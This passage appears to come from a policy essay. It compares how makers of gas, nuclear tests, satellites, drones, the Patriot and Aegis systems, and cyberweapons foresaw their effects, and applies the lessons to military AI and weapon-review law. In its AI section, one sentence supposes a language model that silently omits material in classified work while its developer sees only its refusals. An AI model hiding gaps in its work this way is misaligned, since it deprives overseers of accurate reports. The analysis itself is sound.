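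His evidence comes from nuclear weapons, aviation and digital information systems. Breaking Defense's *Why A 'Human In The Loop' Can't Control AI* (2018), which draws on an interview with him, adds the outbreak of the First World War as an example. European armies had combined railways, telegraphs and mass mobilisation on a scale nobody had tried before. When the Kaiser asked whether Germany could fight Russia without involving France, his generals said no because changing the plan would have thrown the army into chaos. The railway planners had probably predicted train movements very well without foreseeing that their timetable would leave the Kaiser no choice.

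Danzig's claim is almost certain to come true. If an army adopted 50 new technologies and each had only a 5 per cent chance of causing a serious accident, the chance of at least one accident would be 92 per cent. But the claim doesn't show which technology will fail or how often, and Danzig concedes that there is no reliable way to estimate the risks. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of military accidents, cites more encouraging research, which found that crews of the US Navy's nuclear submarines and aircraft carriers have run complex technology very safely. Those crews, though, have had decades to learn how their ships behave.

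### Chlorine at Loos

Chlorine was an ordinary industrial chemical until the German chemist Fritz Haber helped turn it into a weapon. German troops released it at Ypres in April 1915. The British first used it five months later at Loos in northern France, where General Douglas Haig hoped it would make up for a shortage of artillery.

The plan depended on a steady westerly wind. British planners thought German masks would last about half an hour, and they wanted to keep the gas flowing for 40 minutes. They didn't have enough cylinders, so they alternated gas with smoke. Early on 25 September Haig had an aide light a cigarette, saw the smoke drift towards the German lines and let the attack go ahead.

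In the south, the gas helped Scottish troops capture the village of Loos. Farther north, it hung between the lines or drifted back into the British trenches. On one division's front, the officers in charge of the cylinders warned that the wind was wrong, but their commander ordered them to open the valves. By the official count, the gas injured about 2,600 British soldiers, seven of whom died.

The chemists had been right about what chlorine does to the lungs, but the planners struggled with wind that varied along several miles of front and a timetable that left little room to wait for a better one. Strategic effects were easier to foresee. Crown Prince Rupprecht of Bavaria, who commanded a German army, had objected to gas before Ypres. He thought the enemy would certainly copy it if it worked, and could use it far more often because the prevailing wind blew towards the German trenches. He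 was a user of the weapon rather than its maker, and his prediction required no knowledge of chemistry.

### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested an experimental hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The explosion was between two and three times as powerful as expected. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the designers' forecast as 6 to 7 megatons (the energy of 6 to 7 million tons of TNT) and the result as 15. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* puts the forecast at 5 to 6 megatons.

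The error came from the fuel, a solid compound of lithium and heavy hydrogen. About 40 per cent of the lithium was lithium-6, and most of the rest was lithium-7. When a neutron hits lithium-6, it produces tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily and releases a great deal of energy. The designers expected little from lithium-7, but fast neutrons break it up as well:

$$^{7}\mathrm{Li} + n \rightarrow {}^{4}\mathrm{He} + {}^{3}\mathrm{H} + n$$

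The reaction produces helium, tritium (³H) and another neutron. The extra tritium fuelled more fusion, and the extra neutrons split more of the uranium in the bomb. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law article on the risks of particle colliders, the designers' model left this reaction out, and for the same reason a later test in the series, Castle Romeo, yielded 11 megatons, triple its forecast.

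The historian Alex Wellerstein doubts that anyone forgot lithium-7. Replying to a reader of *Castle Bravo revisited* (2013), he notes that the scientists were already planning to test it as a fuel, although they didn't expect good results. If he is right, they misjudged lithium-7 rather than overlooking it. A colleague with a checklist might have caught an oversight, but they probably needed an experiment to correct this mistake.

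Radioactive debris, or fallout, from the test began to reach Rongelap Atoll, 110 miles away, within five hours. About 665 islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat received too much radiation. Most accounts blame the high yield, but Kunkle and Ristvet (2013) reject this explanation in *Castle Bravo*, an official history of the test. The team running the test had asked Los Alamos for an upper limit on the yield, and the actual yield of 15 megatons was within it. Wellerstein gives 6 megatons as the highest forecast, but Kunkle and Ristvet cite the message that reported the limit 11 days before the test. William Ogle, who led the scientific group, had kept aircraft far enough away to allow for an even larger explosion, which may have saved lives.

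Kunkle and Ristvet argue that fallout would have reached the inhabited atolls even at the expected yield, because the size of a mushroom cloud depends only weakly on yield. A 7-megaton test the following month produced a cloud 45 miles wide within ten minutes. The planners' fatal mistake was in predicting where the debris would go.

The planners of the Bravo test had relied on Ivy Mike, a 10.4-megaton test in 1952. Researchers had accounted for only about 5 per cent of Mike's debris, and many planners believed that the rest had stayed in the stratosphere, the upper atmosphere, where it would lose most of its radioactivity before coming down. So for Bravo they calculated fallout from a column 15 miles wide that ended where the stratosphere begins. As safety margins, they assumed 12 hours of significant fallout instead of 6, included smaller particles and widened the danger zone.

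Most of the fallout came from a cloud about 100 miles wide in the stratosphere. It contained pieces of coral big enough to fall more than twice as fast as the planners had assumed. The margins they had added hardly helped, because their calculation left out this main source of fallout.

The Mike test had misled Bravo's planners about fallout. Wellerstein explains that Mike's fallout had blown over open sea, while the radiation monitors seem to have been only on islands. In July 1953 a scientist named Plank reported possible fallout from the upper part of Mike's cloud, but the planners treated it as an academic matter. Before Mike, the task force had moved the people of the nearest inhabited atoll onto a ship. For Bravo, it had less money and Mike had apparently caused no fallout problem, so it tried to avoid evacuations.

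Kunkle worked at Los Alamos and Ristvet at a Pentagon agency, so they had some reason to be lenient, and they stress that simple calculations from earlier tests would not have revealed the danger. Wellerstein considers the radiation disaster "utterly avoidable". These views are compatible, because the planners probably could not have calculated the fallout pattern correctly, but they knew they had lost track of 95 per cent of the debris from the Mike test, and they could have moved the islanders again.

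### Starfish Prime

On 9 July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton bomb about 400 kilometres above the Pacific in a test called Starfish Prime. Physicists expected the test to produce an electromagnetic pulse, a short burst of energy that can damage electrical equipment. The pulse was so much stronger than they had predicted that it drove many of their instruments off the scale. In Hawaii, some 1,400 kilometres away, it put out about 300 street lights, set off burglar alarms and damaged a telephone link.

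The explosion also left electrons trapped in the Earth's magnetic field. Physicists had predicted this effect and confirmed it with small tests in 1958, but American officials expected it to be minor and brief. Some of the electrons remained for years. They damaged at least six satellites, including Ariel 1, which was Britain's first, and Telstar, which the United States launched the day after the test.

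The experts had predicted both the pulse and the radiation but badly underestimated their effects. They lacked the right theory of the pulse. Conrad Longmire, a Los Alamos physicist, worked out its main mechanism only after the test. There were also more satellites than in 1958, so the same radiation could do more harm.

### Consumer drones and Starlink

In 2016 and 2017, Islamic State fighters in Mosul dropped grenades from quadcopters of the kind sold to photographers. DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the market for such drones, programmed its drones not to fly over much of Iraq and Syria, but users found ways round the restriction. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, DJI suspended sales in both countries and said that it made its products for civilian use. Both armies kept buying its drones through other sellers.

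DJI's engineers could predict very accurately how far a drone would fly and how much it could lift. A soldier could tell from those figures alone that it could carry a grenade. The scale of use would have been hard to foresee, with two large armies flying cheap drones along the whole front.

SpaceX built Starlink, a network of internet satellites, mainly to sell broadband to people in remote places. The company switched on the service in Ukraine within hours of a minister's public request in February 2022, and the network soon became essential to Ukrainian forces, who used it to communicate and to control armed drones. A year later SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company had never meant Starlink to be a weapon. She accepted its use for military communications but objected to its use for attacks, and said SpaceX had taken steps to limit that use.

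Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, later said he had refused a Ukrainian request to activate Starlink around Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. He thought agreeing would have made the company complicit in a major act of war. A private supplier thus decided where one side could attack, which is a larger effect than any that Shotwell had called unintended.

Shotwell's statement concerned only what SpaceX intended, which is different from what it could foresee. The US Air Force had been testing Starlink on military aircraft since about 2019, with SpaceX's cooperation. Armies have always used communications to direct attacks, so SpaceX could have expected a front-line army to do the same with Starlink. It was probably much harder to foresee that the company would have to make wartime decisions about particular places at short notice.

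### Two forecasts that came true

In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, wrote a memorandum for the British government on whether anyone could build a uranium bomb. They estimated the critical mass, the smallest amount of uranium-235 that can sustain a chain reaction, at about 600 grams. The real figure for a bare sphere is about 50 kilograms, roughly 80 times more. Their estimate was too low because they had to guess how readily neutrons split the uranium, and they guessed far too high. *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024) nevertheless judges their analysis fundamentally sound and their predictions about the Cold War prescient.

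The *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* warned that wind would spread radioactive material and that the bomb probably couldn't be used without killing large numbers of civilians, which "may make it unsuitable as a weapon for use by this country". It also argued that shelters would offer no effective protection on a large scale, and that the best reply to a German bomb would be the threat of a similar one.

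The bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki did kill large numbers of civilians, though mainly through blast, fire and direct radiation. Windborne fallout did its best-known harm 14 years after the memorandum, at Rongelap. Frisch and Peierls were less accurate about the battlefield. They expected radiation to keep attackers and defenders out of the affected area for several days, but people entered Hiroshima within hours. The bomb had left comparatively little radioactivity there because it exploded high above the ground. The memorandum also didn't prevent the weapon's use, which the British government supported.

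The second forecast came from Chicago in June 1945, a month before the first atomic test. James Franck, who had served in Haber's gas unit in the First World War, led a committee of seven scientists from the American bomb project. Their report, the Metallurgical Laboratory's *Report of the Committee on Political and Social Problems* (1945), predicted that the United States could keep the bomb to itself for a few years at most, because scientists elsewhere knew the basic facts. It said that without international control, an arms race was "certain to ensue" once America revealed the weapon. Wellerstein (2012) notes that the committee also argued against using the bomb on a city without demonstrating it first.

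The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and the arms race lasted for decades. The committee was right about the timing and the outcome, but its account of the cause was incomplete. The Soviet programme had begun during the war, with help from spies inside the American project, so the race had started before any public revelation. International control was never established, so nobody knows whether it would have worked.

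### Which effects did makers foresee best?

In these cases, makers seem to have foreseen strategic effects better than physical ones, but the comparison is unfair because their strategic forecasts were much less precise. Frisch and Peierls were wrong about the amount of uranium and right about deterrence, and Rupprecht understood the consequences of gas before anyone knew how well it would work. A forecast that "an arms race will follow" is easier to get right than one of "6 megatons", and the Bravo designers would have been right too if they had predicted only a very large explosion.

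Numerical forecasts of strategic effects were often wrong. Leslie Groves, the general who ran the American bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need 20 years to build a bomb. In the summer of 1949, the CIA's best guess was 1953, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb within weeks. Danzig told Breaking Defense that there are nine nuclear powers today instead of the dozens that many experts expected in the 1960s. That forecast may have been wrong partly because fear of such an outcome led governments to sign a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons.

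Makers foresaw physical effects best when they had tested the technology under similar conditions. They could often predict the direction of strategic effects without secret information, because rivals want whatever works, but they could seldom predict the size or timing. Tactical effects were the hardest to predict because they depended on local conditions and on how soldiers thought to use the technology. At Ypres, the German command had expected so little from gas that it had too few reserves ready to exploit the gap the gas opened.

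### Which forecasts do people remember?

Writers on technological surprise often mention Castle Bravo but rarely mention tests that went as planned. This selection bias can make forecasts look much less accurate than they are. Suppose makers produce 1,000 forecasts and 900 are correct. If historians write about half of the failures but only 1 per cent of the successes, readers will learn of 50 failures and 9 successes, and the failure rate will seem to be about 85 per cent instead of 10 per cent.

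Correct forecasts also become famous if they are dramatic enough. People still read the Frisch–Peierls memorandum, in which two physicists foresaw the consequences of the bomb, because the bomb worked. The Franck committee's forecast is likewise better known than Groves's, although both came from the same project. Readers will reach different conclusions about whether "the makers" foresaw the arms race depending on which of the two they read.

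We can reduce the bias by looking at every recorded forecast for a single project, which the history by Kunkle and Ristvet makes partly possible. For the Ivy Mike test, Los Alamos expected a yield of 10 megatons, with an outside possibility of 50, and the bomb produced 10.4. In September 1952 oceanographers and engineers met in Chicago to discuss whether the explosion could cause an underwater landslide and a tsunami. They judged the chance too small to justify changing the test much, and no tsunami came. An Air Force officer and an astronomer also concluded, correctly, that there was no appreciable chance of dust from the explosion cooling the Earth.

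For Bravo, the yield stayed within the predicted upper limit, and the winds that mattered most were within about 10 degrees of the forecast. The expected yield and the fallout forecast were wrong. Across the two tests, five of seven forecasts were good, but the islanders' safety depended on one of the two that failed, so the success rate alone is a poor guide to how much harm forecasting errors will do. Seven is also a small number, and the history covers only forecasts that someone wrote down and kept.

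Makers could leave a better record by writing down their forecasts before they begin. In 2018 Jason Matheny, then head of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, had a list of questions to consider before starting a programme. They included how long a rival state would need to turn the technology into a weapon after learning about it, how foreign intelligence could misinterpret the programme, and whether the United States would regret having developed the technology if someone stole or copied it. Written answers, with dates and probabilities, would let others check the successes as well as the failures.

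### How far does the comparison with AI hold?

Experts still look to the nuclear age for guidance on AI, as they did at a February roundtable summarised in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). The most useful parallel is probably the Ivy Mike nuclear test, whose planners mistook a lack of measurements for a lack of fallout. A developer that hears when its model refuses a task, but not when the model leaves something out, could likewise conclude that the model performs well in classified work.

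Competition may have a similar effect. After the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear bomb in August 1953, the United States redirected the Castle tests towards producing a usable weapon as soon as possible. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) argues that there is no AI arms race but warns that belief in one could still lead states to cut corners on testing.

In other respects a language model is more like Starlink than a bomb. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) compares AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine because AI has so many applications. The maker of such a technology can't list all its uses, but can at least assume that soldiers will try whatever they find helpful. SpaceX ran the Starlink network itself and could limit the service when it disliked a use, a power Anthropic lacked with Claude Gov.

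Danzig considers nuclear weapons easier to control than AI. Breaking Defense adds that a bomb can't copy itself or rewrite its own controls. Unlike a bomb, a language model may also help write the assessment on which a government bases its decision about using weapons, so an error in the model can affect the human reaction that a strategic forecaster is trying to predict.

Knowledge of a bomb also lasts longer than knowledge of a language model. Once physicists had measured how lithium-7 reacts, every later designer could allow for it, because the reaction never changes. A developer that corrects a fault in one language model may find a different fault in the next. But bomb designers could test only a few large devices in a series, each at enormous cost, while a developer can run millions of trials before release. Rare errors in a model's output should therefore be easier to find than the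 error in Bravo's yield. Repeating trials may not reveal errors like the one in Bravo's fallout forecast, because the developer could be measuring in the wrong place every time.

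## How did earlier software-driven weapons surprise their builders?

Armed forces relied on software-driven weapons for decades before language models existed. Programmers wrote the code line by line and engineers could read it, but the weapons still surprised their builders and crews. Their record gives some idea of how unpredictable a weapon can be even when people can understand its code.

### The rounding error at Dhahran

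On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks near Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. The Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure* reports that it also wounded 97 people and that the US Army fired no Patriot air-defence missiles at it. The General Accounting Office (GAO), the US Congress's audit agency, traced the failure to how the Patriot's computer handled time.

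According to GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the system's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers. To predict where a missile would appear next, the computer had to convert that count into seconds, which meant multiplying it by 0.1. Computers store numbers in binary, where one-tenth is an endless fraction (0.000110011…), and the Patriot's computer had room for only 24 binary digits. GAO's error figures match a computer that kept 23 places after the point and dropped the rest, so that in place of 0.1 it used

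$$\frac{838{,}860}{2^{23}} \approx 0.0999999046$$

Each tenth of a second therefore came out about 0.0000000954 seconds short. The battery at Dhahran had been running for about 100 hours, or 3.6 million tenths of a second, and the total error was

$$3{,}600{,}000 \times 0.0000000954 \approx 0.343 \text{ seconds}$$

A Scud travels several hundred metres in that time. After first detecting one, the Patriot calculated a small area of sky, called the range gate, where it should appear next, and ignored everything outside. GAO calculated how far the range gate would shift:

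| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

These distances imply a speed of about 2,000 metres per second. Elsewhere, GAO gives a lower speed for a Scud, 3,750 miles per hour, at which the last shift would be about 575 metres. The difference hardly matters, since the Patriot lost its target after about 20 hours.

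The prediction depends on the interval between two time readings, so an equal error in both should almost cancel out. The mathematician Robert Skeel explained later in 1992 that programmers had put a more accurate conversion into some parts of the software but not others, so the errors no longer cancelled.

The Patriot's engineers were wrong about how the Army would use it. They had designed it to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about 1,500 miles per hour, and expected each battery to move every few hours to avoid detection. After four hours of operation, the same clock error would have shifted the range gate by only about 9 metres for a target at that speed. In Saudi Arabia, the Army kept its batteries in fixed positions, ran them for days and faced missiles more than twice as fast.

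On 11 February, two weeks before the attack on Dhahran, the Army office in charge of Patriot software received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours. The system could not track a Scud once the shift reached 50 per cent, which would happen after 20 hours because the shift grows in proportion to time. Officials didn't do this calculation because they assumed that no other users ran their systems for so long. They released a correction on 16 February, and on the 21st they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long. Restarting the system would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

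The Israelis had the data because they had attached recorders to their Patriots. American commanders refused to attach them, fearing that a recorder might shut the system down. The people maintaining the software therefore knew little about how American crews used it, much as Anthropic knew little about the use of Claude on classified networks. Even with a correct clock, the Patriots might not have protected the barracks, since analysts dispute how many Scuds they destroyed in that war.

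### Correct data on the USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's highly automated combat system, Aegis, tracked aircraft and helped the crew classify them. Aegis correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them and mistook it for an F-14 fighter. They had about four minutes after it appeared on radar to decide whether to fire.

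Official investigators mainly blamed human error and suggested that the crew misread the evidence because they expected an attack. In *Machine Failing*, Jeffrey Ding puts more weight on the design. The Aegis display showed an aircraft's altitude but not whether it was rising or falling, so operators had to work that out by comparing readings during combat. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which built Aegis, told Ding that in the 1970s he had argued unsuccessfully for an indicator showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. He acknowledged that his managers had some good reasons to refuse, such as limited screen space. Jaffe was speaking in 2023, so hindsight may have affected his memory.

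A naval officer, Kristen Dotterway, later reconstructed another possible cause. Aegis gave each aircraft a track number. It may have automatically given the airliner a new number and reassigned the old one to an American plane landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. Anyone who then asked about the old number would have been told about the American plane, which was descending. If this is right, the software could have worked as its programmers intended and still misled the crew. Ding disagrees with writers who call the renumbering a freak occurrence, because specialists already knew the risk and an alert would have reduced it.

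The Aegis tests were too easy to reveal such problems. GAO auditors found that crews could work out roughly when and from where a mock attack would come, and what type it would be. Their report appeared three weeks after the shooting, but they had finished their interviews in March, so hindsight can't explain their findings.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. The first was a British Tornado, whose two crew members died on 23 or 24 March (accounts differ). The Patriot's computer classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. Equipment that friendly aircraft use to identify themselves should have exposed the mistake, but it performed poorly. The operators had about a minute to decide, and they accepted the computer's classification. The identification problem had come up in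 many training exercises, and a Pentagon advisory panel wrote that it "remains puzzled" why nobody had fixed it.

After the first accident, commanders ordered the launchers into standby so that someone would check again before a missile was launched. On 2 April electromagnetic interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode and only standby was keeping them from firing, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor destroyed a nearby US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

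John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s, led an Army study of the shootings. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) traces the problem to the automatic mode. Engineers had adapted it from Safeguard, a system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot worked lower down, where objects were much easier to misidentify, and in automatic mode its crew had few opportunities to influence what it did. The Army at first told crews not to use this mode, but became overconfident in it after the Gulf War.

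The Army also cut training and gave the job to less experienced crews, who practised drills by rote and learned to trust the system without question. In Hawley's view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, even if the rules require human control. He thought it wrong to reprimand the officer who gave the order on 2 April, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

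Hawley had warned about these dangers in a 1992 paper. He recalls that a member of the Army's investigating team later told him the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in the invasion. The paper was unpublished at the time and the anecdote comes from Hawley himself, but tests before the war had produced similar incidents. He believes that specialists in his field are very good at predicting what kinds of error people will make with an automated system, but very poor at predicting how many or when. Such forecasts are useful to a designer or trainer, but a pilot can't use them to judge how dangerous the next flight will be.

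The Patriot's error rate depends on which occasions are counted. Paul Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, reports that 2 of its 11 engagements hit friendly aircraft, or 18 per cent. But the advisory panel pointed out that 60 batteries had operated while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, which gave the batteries potentially millions of chances to make such a mistake. If there were two million, the error rate would be one in a million, and by the rule of three, testers would need three million trials without an error to show that the rate was lower than that. The 18 per cent figure is more relevant to an officer who is about to fire, because it counts only the occasions when Patriots fired.

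### Cyberattacks that spread beyond their targets

Attackers can know every line of the malicious software they write without knowing which computers it will reach. Security researchers discovered Stuxnet in 2010, after it had damaged centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's uranium-enrichment plant. By that September, the security company Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 40 per cent of them outside Iran. *The New York Times* reported in 2012 that the United States and Israel had created Stuxnet, but neither government has officially confirmed this.

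Stuxnet's builders designed it to physically damage only particular equipment, so they had considered what might happen if it reached the wrong computers. There are no confirmed cases of it physically damaging anything else. But according to the *Times*, American officials blamed a programming error for its escape from Natanz, which suggests that the builders hadn't expected it to spread so widely.

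The NotPetya attack of June 2017 began in Ukraine but caused far more damage abroad, disrupting companies in dozens of countries. One of them, the Danish shipping firm Maersk, put its losses at up to $300 million, and a White House estimate put the worldwide damage at about $10 billion. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military, and the White House described the attack as part of an effort to destabilise Ukraine. Russia denied responsibility. The Russian oil company Rosneft also reported an attack that day. If NotPetya was the cause, its makers probably didn't foresee how far it would spread, though they may not have tried hard to limit it.

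On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, a cyberattack disabled tens of thousands of modems on a satellite network owned by the American company Viasat. Western governments attributed it to Russia, and Britain said the main target was believed to be the Ukrainian military. Customers elsewhere in Europe also lost their connections. In Germany, the manufacturer Enercon could no longer monitor about 5,800 wind turbines remotely, although they kept producing power. The attackers could easily have known that the network had civilian customers in other countries, but it is unclear whether they knew about the turbines.

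The attackers have not published their forecasts, so outsiders can't always tell whether they didn't expect the damage or didn't care about it. But the damage clearly depended on how thousands of organisations had connected their computers, which the attackers could not have learned from their own code.

### Are such accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will have accidents however carefully people run them. These technologies are complex, meaning their parts can affect one another in ways that designers didn't plan and operators can't easily see. They are also tightly coupled, meaning one failure leads to the next before anyone has time to work out what is happening. Small faults that are individually harmless can then combine into a disaster. Danzig also warns that armed forces will lose control of some technologies,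 but Perrow describes the mechanism in more detail.

His main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Moisture from a leaking seal shut down two cooling pumps. The emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown this. A second valve then opened to release pressure and stuck open, and its indicator failed. All this took 13 seconds, but the operators took 2 hours and 20 minutes to discover that the second valve was open.

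Testing every combination of faults is impractical. A system with 1,000 parts has about 166 million possible combinations of three, and a team that tested 1,000 of them a day would need about 455 years. Even those tests would not cover an accident like the one at Three Mile Island, which involved more than three faults.

*Machine Failing* explains that Perrow also saw a dilemma for managers of systems that are both tightly coupled and complex. Tight coupling requires central control because a small mishap can grow so quickly, but complexity means that people on the spot who understand the system need to make the decisions. Perrow thought no organisation could fully do both.

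The loss of the F/A-18 fits his theory well, since it happened only because a false track, the new standby rule and a misunderstood order combined. Dhahran does not fit it, as Ding points out, because engineers knew the cause and had already written the correction. The Tornado was lost partly because of a fault that exercises had revealed many times. Most of these surprises could have been foreseen, and in several cases somebody knew of the danger but couldn't get it fixed in time.

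The word "inevitable" is also weaker than it sounds. A machine with a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster each year will eventually have one if it runs for ever, but the chance over a 40-year life is only 0.4 per cent. Perrow's more important claim is that nobody can calculate this chance in advance, because the calculation would have to include interactions that nobody has thought of.

Scharre applies Perrow's theory to autonomous weapons. He measures a weapon's "damage potential" by the harm it could do before a person can correct it. That depends on its ammunition, its range, how quickly it attacks and how long the person takes to react. If a weapon needs approval for each attack, an operator can stop it after the first mistake, but one that needs no approval could keep attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition.

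Scharre also warns that identical weapons share the same faults. Suppose each of 1,000 soldiers independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of firing at friendly troops on a given day. Together they will average one such mistake a day. Now suppose 1,000 autonomous weapons run the same software, and on 1 day in 1,000 the conditions make all of them fire at friendly troops. The average is still one mistake a day, but the mistakes come 1,000 at a time, about once every three years, so a test lasting several months would probably miss the fault.

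War makes such surprises more likely, because enemies look for faults to exploit and hide how their own systems work. Scharre compares the danger to the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading helped to push an American share index down by nearly 10 per cent within minutes. No outside party can halt a battle the way a stock exchange can halt trading when prices fall too fast.

Scharre's preferred safeguard is to have a person approve each attack. But people took part in both Patriot shootings and did not prevent them. He answers that the operators could still stop the system before it shot down more aircraft. That advantage depends on operators learning of the first mistake quickly, which is unlikely after a strike deep in enemy territory.

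### Organisations that keep accidents rare

Perrow's critics usually cite the safety record of the US Navy's aircraft carriers and nuclear submarines, and of air traffic control. Researchers who study these "high-reliability organisations" reject his view that managers can't combine central control with local judgement. A carrier's crew follows a strict hierarchy in normal conditions, but authority can pass to the people with the most relevant experience when something goes wrong.

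Their success depends on experienced staff who watch for small errors and learn from them, and on leaders who protect safety from competing goals. Much of the research covers activities outside combat, such as flying from a carrier, where safety is easier to protect than in a battle. Frequent practice must help too. A carrier's crew launches and lands aircraft day after day and sees most of its mistakes at once. A Patriot crew, whose job an Army general described as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", may go years without facing a real missile.

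Hawley wrote in 2017 that Patriot units still did not qualify as high-reliability organisations. The Army had improved the training since 2003 but hardly lengthened it, and it moved people to other jobs before they became experts. He also observed that some high-reliability organisations had to create their own subcultures, often at odds with the larger institution, which makes them hard to copy.

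Experienced people also need to understand the particular system they are using. In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. Its captain had got used to running the navigation system in backup mode, partly because he couldn't understand some of its automatic functions. Doing so removed built-in safeguards, although researchers who study high-reliability organizations usually approve of letting experienced officers bypass a procedure. Investigators also found that the system's technical documentation was poor.

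Ding concludes that safety depends on the builders as well as the crew. Military contractors have traditionally fixed a system's requirements first and asked for users' views near the end, when changes are expensive. GAO's *Software Challenges in Mission-Critical DOD Systems* describes related problems across the Pentagon, including vague requirements and tests that never covered the whole system.

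His counterexample is Kessel Run, a US Air Force unit that develops software in short cycles with constant feedback from users. In August 2021 its planning tool struggled with the number of flights in the evacuation of Kabul. The team made several fixes within 12 hours, and the airlift carried more than 120,000 people. This is only one success, and the software scheduled aircraft rather than controlling a weapon. Changing a weapon's software that quickly leaves less time to test it or retrain its crew. According to Hawley, tests of Patriot upgrades still produced incidents like those of 2003, particularly when events did not follow the script.

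## What do law and military policy require, and are the checks carried out?

Treaties on the conduct of war and armed forces' own policies contain rules meant to catch faults like the Patriot's before a weapon reaches the battlefield. Most of these rules require someone to predict what a weapon will do, but they don't set a figure for how accurate the prediction must be.

### Why a lawful attack needs a forecast

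The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, applies to AI weapons as it does to any other weapon. Armies must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026). Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, sets out these duties in detail.

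Each duty depends on a prediction. The Protocol forbids attacks with weapons whose effects the attacker can't limit as the law requires, so a commander has to know roughly what a weapon will hit. The rule on proportionality bans attacks that "may be expected" to cause excessive civilian harm compared with the military advantage "anticipated". Under the rule on precautions, attackers must do everything feasible to check that a target is military, and must call off the attack if they learn it isn't.

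The law judges commanders on what they could reasonably have known at the time, so a strike isn't unlawful just because it went wrong. But the error rate of a piece of software changes what a reasonable commander should expect. Let q be the probability that a target's label is wrong. The expected number of civilian deaths is then

$$E = (1-q)\,h_{\text{right}} + q\,h_{\text{wrong}}$$

where the two h terms are the deaths to expect if the label is right and if it is wrong. Suppose software labels a building as a barracks. If it is one, a strike will kill 2 civilians nearby, and if it is a school, the strike will kill 100. With an error rate of 1 per cent, the expected toll is about 3. With an error rate of 10 per cent it is about 12, although the officer's screen looks the same.

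Courts don't use such a formula, and a commander can't use an average to dismiss the risk of hitting a school, because he has a separate duty to verify the target. If there is doubt about whether an army is using a school for military purposes, the Protocol requires attackers to presume that it isn't. The Pentagon added a similar presumption to its law-of-war manual in 2023. But the presumption helps only if someone has doubts, and at Minab the old database entry left the reviewers confident.

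### Reviewing a new weapon

Under Article 36 of the Protocol, a state that develops, buys or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Lawyers make that judgement, but they need engineers to tell them what the weapon will do. The lawyers normally consider its expected use, not every conceivable misuse.

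A general-purpose language model hardly has an expected use, since staff can ask it anything. Reviews may also go out of date quickly. In the Vals tests, versions of Claude differed so much in how readily they marked targets that a review of one would have been almost useless for a later one. Lawyers would need to repeat the review with every major update.

Article 36 binds the more than 170 states that have joined the Protocol, including Britain, China, Russia and Ukraine. Israel and Iran are not parties. The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it, though it has reviewed new weapons for legality under its own policy since the 1970s. It also accepts that the basic duties that apply in an attack are customary law, which binds every state.

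Software that only advises may escape review, because no international court has ruled on whether it must be reviewed and each state decides for itself. A government can argue that a program that ranks targets is not a weapon, because it hurts nobody until a person acts on its output. But such a program changes how an army selects what to attack, and so much of the targeting process now runs through systems like Maven that it seems better to me to treat the program as part of a "method of warfare".

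Britain is one country that has accepted the duty. Military lawyers at its Ministry of Defence review new weapons at several stages of their purchase, so they can object before the ministry has spent most of the money. In 2024 the ministry also issued a directive on "dependable" AI that covers advisory software as well as weapons, and requires the parts of the ministry that use AI to name a senior officer responsible for it. This looks sounder than an arrangement that depends on the definition of a weapon. But the ministry does not publish its weapon reviews, so outsiders don't know whether or how often the lawyers have sent an AI system back.

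### The proposal to ban unpredictable weapons

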